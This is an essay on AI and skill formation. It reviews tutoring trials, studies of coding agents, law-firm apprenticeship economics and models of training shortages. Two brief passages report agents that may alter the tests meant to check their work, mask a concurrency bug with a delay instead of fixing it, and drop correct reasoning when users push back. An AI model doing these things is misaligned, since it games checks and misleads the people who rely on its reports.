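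The tutor used the same exercises as the class, and Kestin, the teacher, gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for his students, according to KQED. It also had instructions to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. The researchers recommend such tutors for introducing difficult material, which would leave class time for advanced problem-solving and group projects (quoted in Harvard Gazette, 2024). They did not test whether the tutor could also teach those advanced skills.

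Later trials compared AI with human tutors. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,383 students an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, an expert human tutor, or unrelated videos. They took a practice version of the GRE, a US test for admission to graduate school, before and after. Students with an AI tutor improved by about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or roughly two extra questions out of 27. The AI and human tutors were equally effective overall and in mathematics, but the trial could not establish this for the verbal questions. The cheapest AI tutor cost less than 7 cents per session.

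These were ordinary language models with short instructions, so good tutoring no longer seems to require a specially built system. But because the lesson was compared with unrelated videos, the result shows that it taught students something, but not whether they learned more than they would have by studying alone for an hour, which is roughly what Bastani's textbook group did.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a British classroom trial, tested whether pupils could apply what they had learned to new problems. Pupils helped by an AI tutor under human supervision were about 10 percentage points more likely to solve a new problem than pupils given a fixed hint. They also did about 5 points better than pupils with a human tutor, though chance could explain that difference. There is less evidence on physical skills. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs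 expert instruction* pooled four small trials of simulated surgery and found, with low certainty, a slight advantage for AI over expert teachers.

### Why the results differ

The main experiments compared AI with quite different alternatives:

| Learners | What the AI did | Compared with | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers (Shen and Tamkin) | Answered questions or wrote the code | Instructions and web search | 17 points lower |
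| School students (Bastani and colleagues) | Gave answers | Textbook and notes | 17 percent lower |
| School students (Bastani and colleagues) | Gave hints | Textbook and notes | About the same |
| Support agents (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | Suggested replies | Their own speed before AI | Faster, if they had followed it closely |
| Physics students (Kestin and colleagues) | Taught a lesson | A class with group problem-solving | More than twice the gain |
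| GRE students (Northcutt and colleagues) | Taught for an hour | Unrelated videos | 6 points higher |

Much of the difference seems to depend on whether learners try the task themselves before getting the answer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews further experiments that fit this explanation. In trials with 1,222 people, Liu and colleagues found that AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, enough to move an average person down to about the 34th percentile. The harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. Contractor and Reyes found that students with an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test taken without it, and kept most of the gain a week later. Those who had asked it to explain concepts gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their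 gains when they no longer had it.

Feedback after an attempt works well too. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, which Fan also reports, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. They improved by almost a standard deviation on most measures. The novice counsellors who practised with AI patients improved only when they received feedback.

A tool can hold back too much help. Alsaiari and colleagues followed 329 students for a semester and found that those who got only prompts to reflect on their work often did not know what to do next. Students were about three times as likely to revise their work if the AI told them what to change, and most likely if it gave both kinds of feedback.

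Fan points out a weakness in the argument about trying first. Researchers can randomly assign people a tool, but they have not randomly assigned how much of the thinking people do themselves. Some students use a hint-giving tutor passively, and some study a finished answer closely. Bastani's experiment is good evidence that the design of a tool affects learning. The usage patterns in Shen and Tamkin's study and in Contractor and Reyes's are weaker evidence, because people chose how to use the tools.

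The support agents do not fit the argument very well. They often saw a suggestion before they had thought of a reply, and those who followed the suggestions most seemed to learn most. This may be because the suggestions could take a beginner, one at a time, through the questions an experienced agent asks before deciding what is wrong. The beginner then saw how the customer responded. Over a few hundred chats, this is a lot like working beside an expert. Finished code contains the result of an expert's decisions but doesn't show the alternatives or why they would have failed. The radiology trainees in He and colleagues' trials also learned from an AI whose answers they could see, and they could compare each answer with the whole scan.

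The tests also differed. The researchers measured how fast the support agents did their usual job, while the programmers had to explain how a library works and find errors in unfamiliar code. Someone could become much faster at ordinary chats and still fail a test like that. Nobody gave the support agents unusual problems to diagnose alone, which would have shown whether they were learning to handle hard cases.

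Most of these tests also came very soon after the work or study. The programmers took their quiz within minutes, and the GRE students were tested on the same day. Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days. Fan reports that those who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally. The support agents' records cover about five months after they got AI. Fan also cites data, without a control group, from an online learning platform with 3.2 million interactions. After ChatGPT came out, students there spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered but rose on unsupervised ones. None of the experiments followed anyone for the years it takes to become an expert.

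### Beginners who supervise coding agents

Most of the experiments above used chatbots, which answer when someone asks. A programmer with a coding agent may only describe what the program should do and check the result, without writing any code. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning further, because agents require even less from the user.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested how well people understand code an agent has written for them. They had 54 computer science students build a website for a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that explained syntax and gave short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew they would be tested afterwards.

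The students with the agent built better websites in less time, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. They then had to add three features, including a reset button, with only the limited chatbot to help. They did not do much better than the other students, even though they started from more complete websites. Among students whose first websites were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse at adding the features.

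With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced websites as accurate as those of students who knew a lot, but understood the websites less well. A manager who judges juniors by the work they submit would not notice this difference in understanding.

Checking the agent's work carefully seemed to help only somewhat. The six students who let changes through without reviewing them averaged 62 percent on the questions, and the seven who accepted changes file by file averaged 78 percent. The careful students also knew more to begin with, and they still scored lower on average than students who had written their own code. Several students said they saw no need to look at the code because they could see that the website worked.

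The questions may exaggerate the harm. Some asked students to recognise pieces of their own code, which is easier for someone who typed them. Others asked how the website would change if a given piece of code changed. These are closer to what a programmer does when something breaks, and they were the only type on which the agent users did not do clearly worse. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025. Newer agents can work for hours on much larger programs, so their users see a smaller share of the code.

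Beginners can also practise supervising AI. In *AgentForge* (2026), novices took on different roles in a team of AI agents that repairs software. All completed the exercises in planning and writing a repair, but only 81 percent completed the code review exercise. Reviewers often had to return to earlier steps because the final tests failed. Reviewing may therefore be harder to learn than the work an agent takes over, although the design of the exercises could also explain the difference.

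Studies of how professionals supervise AI agents usually start with people who can already do it. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) observed 19 developers, chosen because they had enough experience to judge an agent's output critically. Such studies can describe good supervision, but they cannot show how someone who has always worked with agents would learn it.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an operator with no formal training in software engineering who used a coding agent to build a healthcare platform that is now in real use. The operator could not have built it alone. The operator learned from failures, responding to them by adding a new check or changing how to review the agent's work. Learning this way is risky in healthcare because the operator discovered each weakness only after it had caused a failure. A single success also cannot show how many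 similar attempts fail.

The next generation of supervisors may not need to read code. Programmers stopped checking the machine instructions that compilers produce long ago, and rely on tests and mathematical proofs instead. But *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* notes that a compiler translates exact instructions, while an agent has to guess what the user left unsaid and may change the tests that are supposed to check its work. Someone still has to notice when the agent has built the wrong thing, though that may depend more on knowing what the program is for than on knowing how it works.

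### Preceptors for junior programmers

In *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, two senior Microsoft engineers, Russinovich and Hanselman, propose a way to train juniors who work with agents. They argue that agents make experienced programmers much faster but slow down beginners, who can't yet tell good output from bad. This gives companies a reason to hire only experienced people, and employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI has already fallen. InfoQ's *Microsoft's Russinovich and Hanselman Warn AI Is Hollowing out the Junior Developer* (2026) describes the article as a peer-reviewed opinion piece.

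In one of their examples, a program crashed occasionally because two parts of it acted in the wrong order. The agent added a short pause, which made the crash less likely to appear in tests but left the fault in place, and a beginner might miss this. When an engineer objected, the agent replied that its reasoning had been wrong. But agents may also abandon correct reasoning when a user objects, so asking the agent whether it was sure would not have helped a junior much. To judge the fix, someone had to understand how the parts of the program coordinate. Newer agents probably make this kind of mistake less often, which also gives juniors fewer chances to see one.

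Russinovich and Hanselman want companies to keep hiring juniors and accept that they will reduce output at first. Each junior would work in a real product team under a preceptor, a senior engineer trained to teach. The term comes from nursing, according to LeadDev. A preceptor would have three to five juniors for at least a year and include them in design decisions, debugging and reviews of the agent's work. Juniors would question the agent's output and ask why it failed, while the preceptor explained judgements that experienced engineers usually make without comment. In the traditional arrangement they describe, each technical lead often has about ten juniors, whose main purpose is to get work done.

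They also propose a mode for coding assistants that would ask juniors questions before writing any code, explain its decisions, quiz them and keep track of their weaknesses. Preceptors could read the chat logs to see where each junior needs help. They could also see whether a junior was asking about concepts or just pasting in errors, which nobody can tell from the finished code. The results from mathematics and physics suggest that such a mode could prevent at least some of the harm.

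The article reports no results from a preceptor programme. Its account of Microsoft's work mainly shows how little work agents leave for junior engineers. On one project, seven engineers working part-time produced a preview of a new product in ten weeks, and AI wrote 98 percent of its more than 110,000 lines of code. Preceptors would also have less time for such projects, and their time is worth more than it was before agents.

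AI companies have already built part of the proposal. Claude Code has modes that explain the agent's choices or leave some of the work to the user, and ChatGPT has a study mode. But users have to choose these modes, and many may not want to. Balepur's students knew they understood less of the code when the agent wrote it, but still preferred to use it. A junior with a deadline has even more reason to ask for finished code, unless a preceptor who reads the logs has also allowed time for these slower modes.

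## Law firms: trainees who pay for training with routine work

Russinovich and Hanselman's preceptors would reduce a software company's output for at least a year. Large law firms have long trained beginners without that loss because clients paid for the beginners' work. In US firms, a first-year associate is a lawyer straight out of law school who reviews documents, checks contracts and does basic research. A firm can bill a first-year's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour, according to *The AI Becker problem*, a Silicon Continent essay by Luis Garicano, the economist who also modeled why firms pass rare problems up to specialists. An associate who bills 2,000 hours a year at those rates brings in $800,000 to $1.2 million, enough to cover the associate's salary and help pay for the hours partners spend correcting drafts.

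Trainees learn much more from some of this work than from the rest. In *The training crisis*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins write that lawyers acquire judgement by drafting hundreds of clauses, sitting in on dozens of negotiations and having a senior partner severely criticise their work and explain why. Associates also spend long hours on tasks like changing dates on financial documents. These tasks earn the firm just as much per hour, but associates learn almost nothing from them.

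### Becker's problem

The economist Gary Becker distinguished specific training, which is useful only to the firm that provides it, from general training, which is useful to any employer. Learning a firm's filing system is specific, but most of what a young lawyer learns is general. A firm that pays to teach general skills may lose the money, because a rival that spent nothing on training can offer the trained worker a higher wage.

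Becker argued that workers can pay for general training themselves, for example by accepting low wages while they learn. But many beginners can't afford to, and a lender can't repossess a skill if the borrower stops paying. Other economists have pointed out that firms sometimes pay for general training, because rivals can't easily tell how well someone has been trained or changing jobs is difficult.

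Associates can also pay for their training by doing billable routine work. They bring in more than they cost, and the firm keeps the difference. But if the firm teaches everything in the first year, an associate can still leave before the firm has recovered its costs.

### How a senior sells knowledge gradually

Garicano and Rayo (2017), in *Relational knowledge transfers*, model how a senior would train someone who has no money, cannot borrow and may leave at any time with everything learned so far. The senior can teach any amount at any moment, at no cost. Neither can make a binding promise, so the trainee stays only because there is more to learn. The senior therefore teaches a little at a time, and the trainee works in return for each piece of knowledge.

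Their model divides time into periods, but the arithmetic is simpler if time runs continuously. Let *x* be the value of what the trainee can produce in a year, and let *r* be the annual discount rate, which measures how much less people value money that arrives later. Learning a little more raises yearly output by *dx* from then on, which is worth *dx*/*r* today. The trainee pays for this by working unpaid for a short time *dt*, which gives the senior *x dt*. The senior teaches just enough to make the exchange worthwhile:

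*x dt* = *dx*/*r*

The trainee's output therefore grows at the rate *r*. Suppose the senior begins by teaching the trainee enough, for free, to produce *x*₀ a year, and training ends when the trainee produces *y*, the output of an expert. This takes (1/*r*) ln(*y*/*x*₀) years. The trainee's output grows at the same rate at which the senior discounts it, so every year of work is worth *x*₀ to the senior at the start. The senior's total profit is then

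(*x*₀/*r*) ln(*y*/*x*₀)

The senior has to balance the length of training against the value of each year. When *r* is 10 percent, a trainee who starts at a tenth of an expert's output works for 23 years, but the early work is worth so little that the senior's profit is only 2.3 years of an expert's output. A trainee who starts at four-fifths is productive immediately but has little left to learn and leaves after 2.2 years, so the senior's profit is 1.8 years' worth. Profit is highest when *x*₀ is *y*/*e* (*e* is about 2.718), or about 37 percent of an expert's output. Training then lasts 1/*r*, or ten years, and the senior earns *y*/(*er*), or 3.7 years of an expert's output.

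In the model, the trainee gains only from the knowledge the senior gives at the start without asking for work in return, because the trainee does work worth as much as everything taught after that. The senior could teach everything on the first day, but spreads it over ten years only to collect more work. Training lasts longer when both people are more patient, and would take 20 years at a discount rate of 5 percent.

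Real associates are paid, often well. The unpaid work in the model corresponds to the gap between what they produce and what they earn, which is how Rayo describes the bargain in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). Trainees may also give extra effort in exchange for training. In *Training and Effort Dynamics in Apprenticeship*, Fudenberg and Rayo (2019) find that the most profitable contract has apprentices work inefficiently hard for low or no wages.

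### What AI does to the bargain

AI can now do much of the routine work that trainees used to do in exchange for training. Garicano and Rayo (2025) add this to their model in *Training in the Age of AI*. The result depends on what they call the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. An earlier abstract of theirs compares the fully trained person with AI working alone. The two comparisons are nearly equivalent, because a novice who barely outperforms AI produces about as much as it does.

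In the simplified version above, call that novice's output *a*. A trainee who produces less than *a* has nothing to offer, so the senior must start the trainee at *a* or higher. If the ratio *y*/*a* is above *e*, this changes nothing, because the senior would have started the trainee higher than *a* anyway. If the ratio is below *e*, the senior starts the trainee at *a*, training shortens to (1/*r*) ln(*y*/*a*) years, and the profit is (*a*/*r*) ln(*y*/*a*). (In Garicano and Rayo (2013), in *Relational Knowledge Transfers*, the working paper behind the 2017 article, training follows the same path when a trainee arrives already able to produce more than 37 percent of an expert's output.) With a discount rate of 10 percent, the results are:

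| Expertise leverage ratio | Trainee's starting output (% of expert's) | Years of training | Senior's profit (years of an expert's output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 or more | 37 | 10 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 50 | 6.9 | 3.5 |
| 1.5 | 67 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 1.2 | 83 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

The senior loses only about 6 percent of the profit at a ratio of 2, but more than half at a ratio of 1.2. Whether training still pays then depends on the cost of taking on a trainee. If recruiting and supervising a trainee cost as much as two years of an expert's output, training would still pay at a ratio of 1.5 but not at 1.2. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, likewise warns that the supply of trainees is most likely to collapse where these initial costs are high.

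Trainees who are still hired do better when the ratio is low, because they get more knowledge for free and finish sooner. A firm that promotes its juniors faster is therefore not necessarily giving up on training, but the danger is that it stops hiring them.

AI can also make training more profitable by raising what an expert can produce. Rayo describes a race between a rising floor, which is what AI produces alone, and a rising ceiling, which is what an expert produces with AI. Suppose a trained lawyer used to produce 100 units a year and now produces 200 with AI, while AI alone produces 100. The ratio of the expert's output to AI's is 2, below the threshold of *e*, but the senior's profit has risen from 368 units to 693. If AI had instead left the expert at 100 and could produce 83 alone, the profit would have fallen to about 150. A ratio above *e* guarantees that training is at least as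 profitable as it was before AI, but at a lower ratio it may or may not be.

The simplified version is probably too optimistic about low ratios, because it credits the senior with everything the trainee produces. Where AI could have done part of that work for almost nothing, hiring the trainee adds less than the table shows.

Nobody seems to know the ratio for any real occupation. In a December 2025 interview with Epoch AI, an AI research group, Garicano said there was no empirical evidence on it yet and invited others to measure it. The interviewer pointed out that an estimate made three years earlier would already be useless. Such rapid change is also a problem for the bargain, because a first-year associate works now in return for knowledge that will pay off over decades. If associates expect AI to overtake partners within that time, the knowledge is worth less to them, and they will want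 more of their pay in cash.

### How well the assumptions fit a law firm

The assumption that seniors deliberately hold back knowledge is the hardest to check, and Garicano and Rayo support it only with anecdotes. Lawyers complain of years of drudgery while they "pay their dues". Consulting firms move juniors between clients and types of problem, although most partners are specialists. Moving juniors around could stop them from becoming good enough at one type of problem to set up alone. But partners may hand out drudgery simply because someone has to do it, and that would look the same from outside.

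The model also puts no limit on how fast a trainee can learn, but a lawyer can't absorb dozens of negotiations in an afternoon, however willing the teacher is. If the trainee learns more slowly than the bargain requires, the year's learning is worth less than the year's work, and the firm has to pay the difference in wages. At a ratio of 1.2, firms are therefore unlikely to produce the same experts in under two years. They would either pay for longer training or end up with less capable lawyers.

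AI may also make it harder for partners to withhold knowledge. An associate who can ask an AI to explain an unfamiliar clause no longer has to wait for a partner's explanation. This helps the associate, but it leaves the partner with less to offer in exchange for the associate's routine work. The partner could still control access to clients and negotiations, much as surgeons control trainees' access to the surgical robot.

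If trainees could borrow, they could pay for training with money. Loans for professional degrees exist, but Garicano told Epoch AI that they often depend on government guarantees. Selling a share of one's future earnings works even worse, because people who keep less of what they earn have less reason to work hard. Garicano's one exception was professional football, where a club that trained a player can collect a fee when the player moves to another team.

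Small loans might not shorten training anyway. In the 2013 working paper, a trainee with some money hands it over but learns no faster unless the sum exceeds the value of the free start, which is 3.7 years of an expert's output at a 10 percent discount rate. If seniors compete for trainees, even a small sum speeds up training. Where AI has made training unprofitable, a payment of any size gives the firm more reason to hire.

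Binding trainees to stay would help too. Rayo suggests in Kellogg Insight that trainees could agree to work for lower pay for an extended period after they finish, though this would be costly for them. Even without such an agreement, if a lawyer is worth more with the firm's name and clients than without them, the firm can keep part of the difference after training ends. Garicano and Rayo show that training is then shorter, because the firm no longer has to earn its whole profit before the trainee is fully trained. Prestigious firms may therefore still be able to afford training when small ones no longer can.

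Rayo prefers that universities prepare students well enough to outperform AI from their first day at work. This would save firms the cost of getting beginners to that level. But in the model the free start costs the senior nothing, so having a university provide it doesn't increase the senior's profit. Better education would help the bargain more if it also raised what lawyers can eventually do, and Rayo does think that teaching broad principles would make people better at directing AI and judging its output.

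### Fewer hours to bill

Law firms have already lost some of the routine work. Engelland (2026), in *Move over, "Death of the billable hour"*, reports on a legal technology conference in New York in March 2026. Barclay Blair of DLA Piper, a large international firm, said due diligence on some types of financial contract had fallen from 15 to 20 hours to two, and might soon need none. At the rates Garicano gives, the bill for a first-year lawyer's time on such a job would drop from $6,000–$12,000 to around $1,000. The firm could charge a fixed price and keep the saving, but Matthew Kohel, a partner at another firm, said clients were not pushing much for alternatives to hourly billing.

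Clients can also stop paying for junior work by doing it themselves. In January 2026 the telecoms company AT&T launched an in-house legal unit of about 38 people that relies heavily on AI. AT&T has moved thousands of hours of work to the unit from outside firms and plans to cut its national list of firms from about 30 to between 18 and 20, according to LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026). It is unclear how many of those hours were junior lawyers' work. Other clients may follow if their firms don't become cheaper or faster. LawFuel also reports that 70 percent of in-house lawyers expect AI to make outside firms more productive, but only 6 percent think most of the firms they use have delivered those gains.

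The Australian law firm MinterEllison told the *Australian Financial Review* in 2026 that it was cutting its graduate intake, partly because of AI (Neely, 2026, *Legal AI raises US$550m as firms cut graduate intakes*). One firm's decision is weak evidence about the whole profession, and this one may also have had ordinary causes such as weak demand. National hiring data are better evidence of a general decline.

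### Training hours that no client pays for

Other firms have started to pay for some training directly. Above the Law (2025) reported in November that Ropes & Gray, a Boston firm with more than 1,500 lawyers, would let first-year associates spend up to 400 of their required 1,900 billable hours learning to use AI. The firm does not charge clients for these hours. It has since extended the scheme to trainees and newly qualified lawyers in Europe. Holtzman Vogel, another US firm, says it credits associates in their first three years with up to 100 hours a year, which they can also spend on supervised case simulations.

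At $400 to $600 an hour, 400 hours would be worth $160,000 to $240,000 per associate each year. The real cost is lower if AI has left associates with less to bill. Billable credit matters because an associate with a target of 1,900 hours has little reason to spend evenings on anything that doesn't count toward it. In a statement from Ropes & Gray (2026), partner Elizabeth Reza said that billable credit put the work "on the same page" as associates' other work.

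Skill with AI is general, so Becker's argument implies that firms should be reluctant to pay for it. But Ropes & Gray benefits from the training right away. In one competition, 25 teams of first-years and summer associates built AI tools for real legal work, and the firm plans to use them. Associates also still have to bill about 1,500 hours. The prospect of learning more may keep them from leaving, as it does in the model.

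These schemes mostly teach associates to use AI, which covers only part of what routine work used to teach them. The uses Law Gazette lists for the Ropes & Gray hours include mastering the firm's tools, testing new ones and writing prompts for client projects. Roberts and Wilkins estimate that people can develop such skills in weeks or months, whereas legal judgement takes years. AI might speed up part of that development. Ropes & Gray (2026) describes a first-year who used AI to quickly analyse an unfamiliar type of agreement by comparing it with public filings, and Reza said the associate had been "sort of 'seniorized'". But the example only shows what the associate could do with AI, and the programmers and students in earlier experiments did better work with it than they could explain or repeat alone.

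Simulated matters come closer to teaching judgement. At the New York conference, Abdi Shayesteh, whose company AltaClaro sells legal training, described simulations of depositions, the sworn questioning of witnesses before trial. Associates practise the questioning, deal with an opposing lawyer's objections and get immediate feedback from an AI. Kate Orr of the law firm Orrick said this lets them fail in private instead of in front of the partners. Most associates rarely see a courtroom in their first seven years, so simulations could give them practice that routine work never did. Andrew Medeiros of Troutman Pepper Locke predicted that simulated matters would become a standard part of training. Engelland does not report whether associates who trained this way do better with real witnesses.

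Simulation also doesn't replace the lost revenue, because clients don't pay for practice depositions. It may even make associates harder to keep, since they could learn to run a case sooner and leave before doing much work in return for their training.

Garicano has suggested that firms could hire fewer juniors and train them by having them review AI's output. Juniors would still do some of their training on client work, but clients would have to agree to pay for a beginner's review. Speakers on one panel at the conference discussed how a client could trust AI to find everything important in 5,000 pages of documents. They answered that the person who used to read those pages was often one of the firm's least experienced lawyers, and asked why anyone would trust that person more than the AI.

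## Whether firms across the economy train too few people

A law firm that stops taking on trainees can still hire experienced lawyers from elsewhere, as long as enough other firms keep training. If all firms stop, they will eventually run short of experienced lawyers, even though each did what paid best at the time. Economists have recently modelled how AI could cause such a shortage across a whole economy. Their models differ on how it would happen and whether it would correct itself.

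### Fewer places with the best mentors

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) describes an economy in which each beginner works for one expert and later becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. Beginners do the routine tasks that machines can't do, and each expert needs more than one beginner. The best experts therefore pass their skill on to more than one person, while the worst pass it on to nobody, so average skill rises from one generation to the next.

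In Ide's numerical example, each working expert employs 1.7 beginners. If there are 100 experts and 100 beginners, the beginners all work for the best 59 experts. If machines then take over more of the routine tasks and each working expert needs only 1.2 beginners, the same 100 beginners work for the best 83 experts. Every beginner still has a job, but some learn from worse experts than before.

If each expert employs *n* beginners, output in the long run grows by a factor of *n*^θ per generation, where θ is larger when the very best experts are further ahead of the rest. Ide sets θ at 0.5, so a fall in *n* from 1.7 to 1.2 cuts growth per generation from about 30 percent (√1.7 ≈ 1.30) to about 10 percent (√1.2 ≈ 1.10). At first the machines raise output by 68 percent, because they do the tasks better than beginners and more experts can find beginners to employ. After three generations, slower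 growth has cancelled that gain. Ide chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast its effects.

Markets fail to prevent this because beginners, like the trainees in Garicano and Rayo's model, can offer only their work in exchange for training. At most, they can work for nothing (Ide counts very long hours for modest pay as a version of this), but a place with a top expert is worth more than their unpaid work. An expert who replaces a beginner with a machine loses only the beginner's labour and ignores the extra income that the beginner and the beginner's own trainees would have earned. Whether society loses overall depends on how much weight it gives to that future income.

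There is some evidence that early mentors matter this much, though none of it involves AI. Ide cites research showing that economists who finished their studies when universities were hiring little started at lower-ranked institutions and were less productive researchers for years. At one large company, younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. In the model, automating a task does no harm if the task never exposed the beginner to the expert's thinking. For example, an associate who changes dates on financial documents probably loses little when a machine takes over that task.

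### Learning that no firm counts

*Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, April 2026) models learning without mentors. In the model, people learn from the tasks they do, and they learn faster when workers in their industry do a wider range of tasks. If the industry performs *f* tasks and automates *a* of them, workers' skill grows at the rate δ(*f* − *a*), where δ measures how much people learn from work.

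A single firm is too small to change that rate, and its workers' skills are just as useful to its rivals, so it has no reason to consider learning when it decides what to automate. An offer to accept lower pay could change the firm's decision only if many workers made it together, and each would rather leave that to the others.

The same technology, at the same price, can then support two different economies. In the first, people spend a long time learning as workers before they become managers. Skilled labour is plentiful, which keeps workers' wages low, so firms automate less and leave more tasks to learn from. In the second, people learn little and move into management early. The few remaining workers are expensive, so firms automate more, which leaves even less to learn from. People are better off over their lifetimes in the first economy, although they earn less per unit of skill as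 workers. Firms make almost the same profit in both, so they have little reason to try to move from the second to the first. (If people learn little from their work anyway, there may be only one possible outcome.)

Afrouzi and colleagues have since revised these results in conference slides from summer 2026. They find that an economy's current stock of skill determines which long-run state it moves towards, and that the market outcome is inefficient only when the price of the technology is in a middle range. If the technology is cheap enough, even a planner who counts the full value of learning would let it replace all workers and end their learning. This result relies on the assumption that technology can do any worker's task at some cost, so it might not hold in an occupation where some exceptions still need a trained person.

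### A hiring freeze and the shortage that follows

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, predict swings in hiring that eventually die out. A simple version of their model shows why. Suppose an industry has 100 tasks to do in each period. A senior can do 1.5 tasks and a junior 1, and there are 40 of each. At the end of each period, half the seniors leave. Half the juniors become seniors, and the other half leave too. The 20 new seniors exactly replace the 20 who left. Then AI lets each senior do 2 tasks:

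| Period | Seniors | Juniors |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 35 | 30 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 35 |
| In the long run | 33.3 | 33.3 |

In period 1, the 40 seniors do 80 tasks, so the industry needs only 20 juniors. Only 10 of them become seniors, too few to replace the 20 who leave. In period 2, the 30 remaining seniors do 60 tasks, and the industry needs 40 juniors again. The swings then get smaller. Friebel and colleagues call juniors who look for work during the freeze a lost cohort, while those who come just after it benefit from the shortage of seniors.

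With the numbers from one of the paper's simulations, the swing is much larger. The number of juniors falls from about 43 to less than one, then returns to about 40 in the next period.

In the long run, the ratio of juniors to seniors equals the share of seniors who leave in each period divided by the share of juniors who become seniors. This ratio does not depend on how much work each person can do, so in the example it returns to one. If AI also helped juniors learn faster, the ratio would stay lower, because fewer juniors would be needed to replace the seniors who leave. A permanent fall in the ratio is therefore not always a sign of trouble.

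In the basic model, firms have no reason to keep spare juniors, because they can hire seniors from each other. A firm whose seniors need firm-specific knowledge cannot do this, so a hiring freeze reduces its own future value. This gives it a reason to hire more evenly over time.

The model probably understates the difficulty of handling exceptions. It assumes juniors can do any senior's work, only more slowly, so the industry always completes its 100 tasks. If only seniors can resolve exceptions, some would go unresolved in period 2. If it takes five years to become a senior, the swings would still be under way fifteen years after AI arrived. The model also assumes that juniors who have work learn from it at least as well as before.

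The warning sign therefore differs across the three models. In Friebel's, it is a sharp drop in junior hiring, which should later reverse. In Ide's, it is beginners moving to worse mentors, which can happen without a change in hiring. In Afrouzi's, it is a narrower range of tasks for people to learn from.

### When AI gives beginners more to learn from

AI could also increase the number of beginners who learn from the best experts. In an extension of Ide's model, an expert can run as many projects at once as they have time to supervise. If AI reduces the beginners on each project from 1.7 to 1.2 but lets the expert run two projects instead of one, the expert trains 2.4 beginners instead of 1.7. The expert would need to run only about 1.4 projects to train as many as before.

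Ide thinks this effect has been too weak so far. If machines are only slightly better than beginners, they save the expert little time. If the remaining human tasks set the pace of a project, even excellent machines save little time. The first condition looks less plausible now that coding agents can do much of a junior programmer's work, but the second may still apply.

AI may also create new work for beginners. Spreadsheets took over arithmetic that clerks used to do, but by making calculation much easier, they also created new work for junior analysts, such as cleaning up data and checking complex formulas. Ide cites an estimate that 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles introduced since 1940. New work helps in Ide's model if it leads the best experts to hire more beginners, and in Afrouzi's if it adds more tasks than automation removes.

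If AI takes only an occupation's simpler tasks and adds no new ones, the occupation may become better paid but harder to enter. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, compared 303 US occupations in 1980 and 2018. Wages rose and employment fell, relative to other occupations, where automation had removed the simpler tasks. The reverse happened where it had removed the tasks that required expertise.

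Computers took over much of the basic bookkeeping that accounting clerks did, leaving them the problem-solving. The number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly wage rose from about $13 to $18 after inflation. Inventory clerks, by contrast, lost their more skilled tasks, such as calculating prices, and kept tasks such as counting and stocking. Their number rose from about 540,000 to 1.48 million, and their wage fell from about $14.30 to $12.40.

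Autor and Thompson argue that a worker must be able to do every task left in the job, so when the simple tasks disappear, fewer people qualify and those who do become more valuable. They acknowledge another possible explanation, that accounting clerks became so productive that employers needed fewer of them.

Higher wages should encourage more people to train for an occupation. But if people learned the difficult tasks by doing the simple ones, many of the people those wages attract will have no way to qualify. Autor and Thompson's explanation concerns who can already do the work, so it doesn't establish whether newcomers can still learn it.

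### A tax on automation and a subsidy for new work

In their April paper, Afrouzi and colleagues propose taxing the profits that firms make from automated tasks and subsidising what firms spend on creating new tasks. Both measures are necessary because firms in their model automate too much and create too little new work. A tax on all AI could backfire, since managers also use AI to create tasks that workers can learn from.

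The tax and the subsidy have the same rate. Let κ be the share of workers' wages that a planner would ignore when comparing the cost of workers and machines, because employing people also produces learning that firms don't count. The rate is then

1 − (1 − κ)^(η − 1)

where η measures how slowly the value of extra output falls as a task produces more of it. In the paper's numerical example η is 4, so if κ were 5 percent, the tax and the subsidy would both be about 14 percent. A wage subsidy would also discourage automation and encourage new work. However, it would lead firms to produce too much in the tasks that people already do.

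The formula is hard to use because nobody has measured κ. A government would also have to distinguish a firm's profits on automated tasks from its other profits, which would be difficult when the same AI system drafts routine contracts and helps partners develop new services. The summer slides also raise a timing problem. If the market goes wrong only when AI is neither very expensive nor very cheap, the tax might be needed for just a few years.

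Ide suggests subsidising junior jobs that come with good mentors, or giving public support to training like a medical residency. Governments could also tax or limit tools that automate entry-level work. Subsidising junior jobs with good mentors seems more practical, because an official can more easily check whether a beginner has a mentor than whether a task is new. Firms might still claim the money for mentors who do little teaching.

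### Whether the intake of beginners is falling

The best-known evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month. The paper ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with or do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the top two fifths of this ranking and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths.

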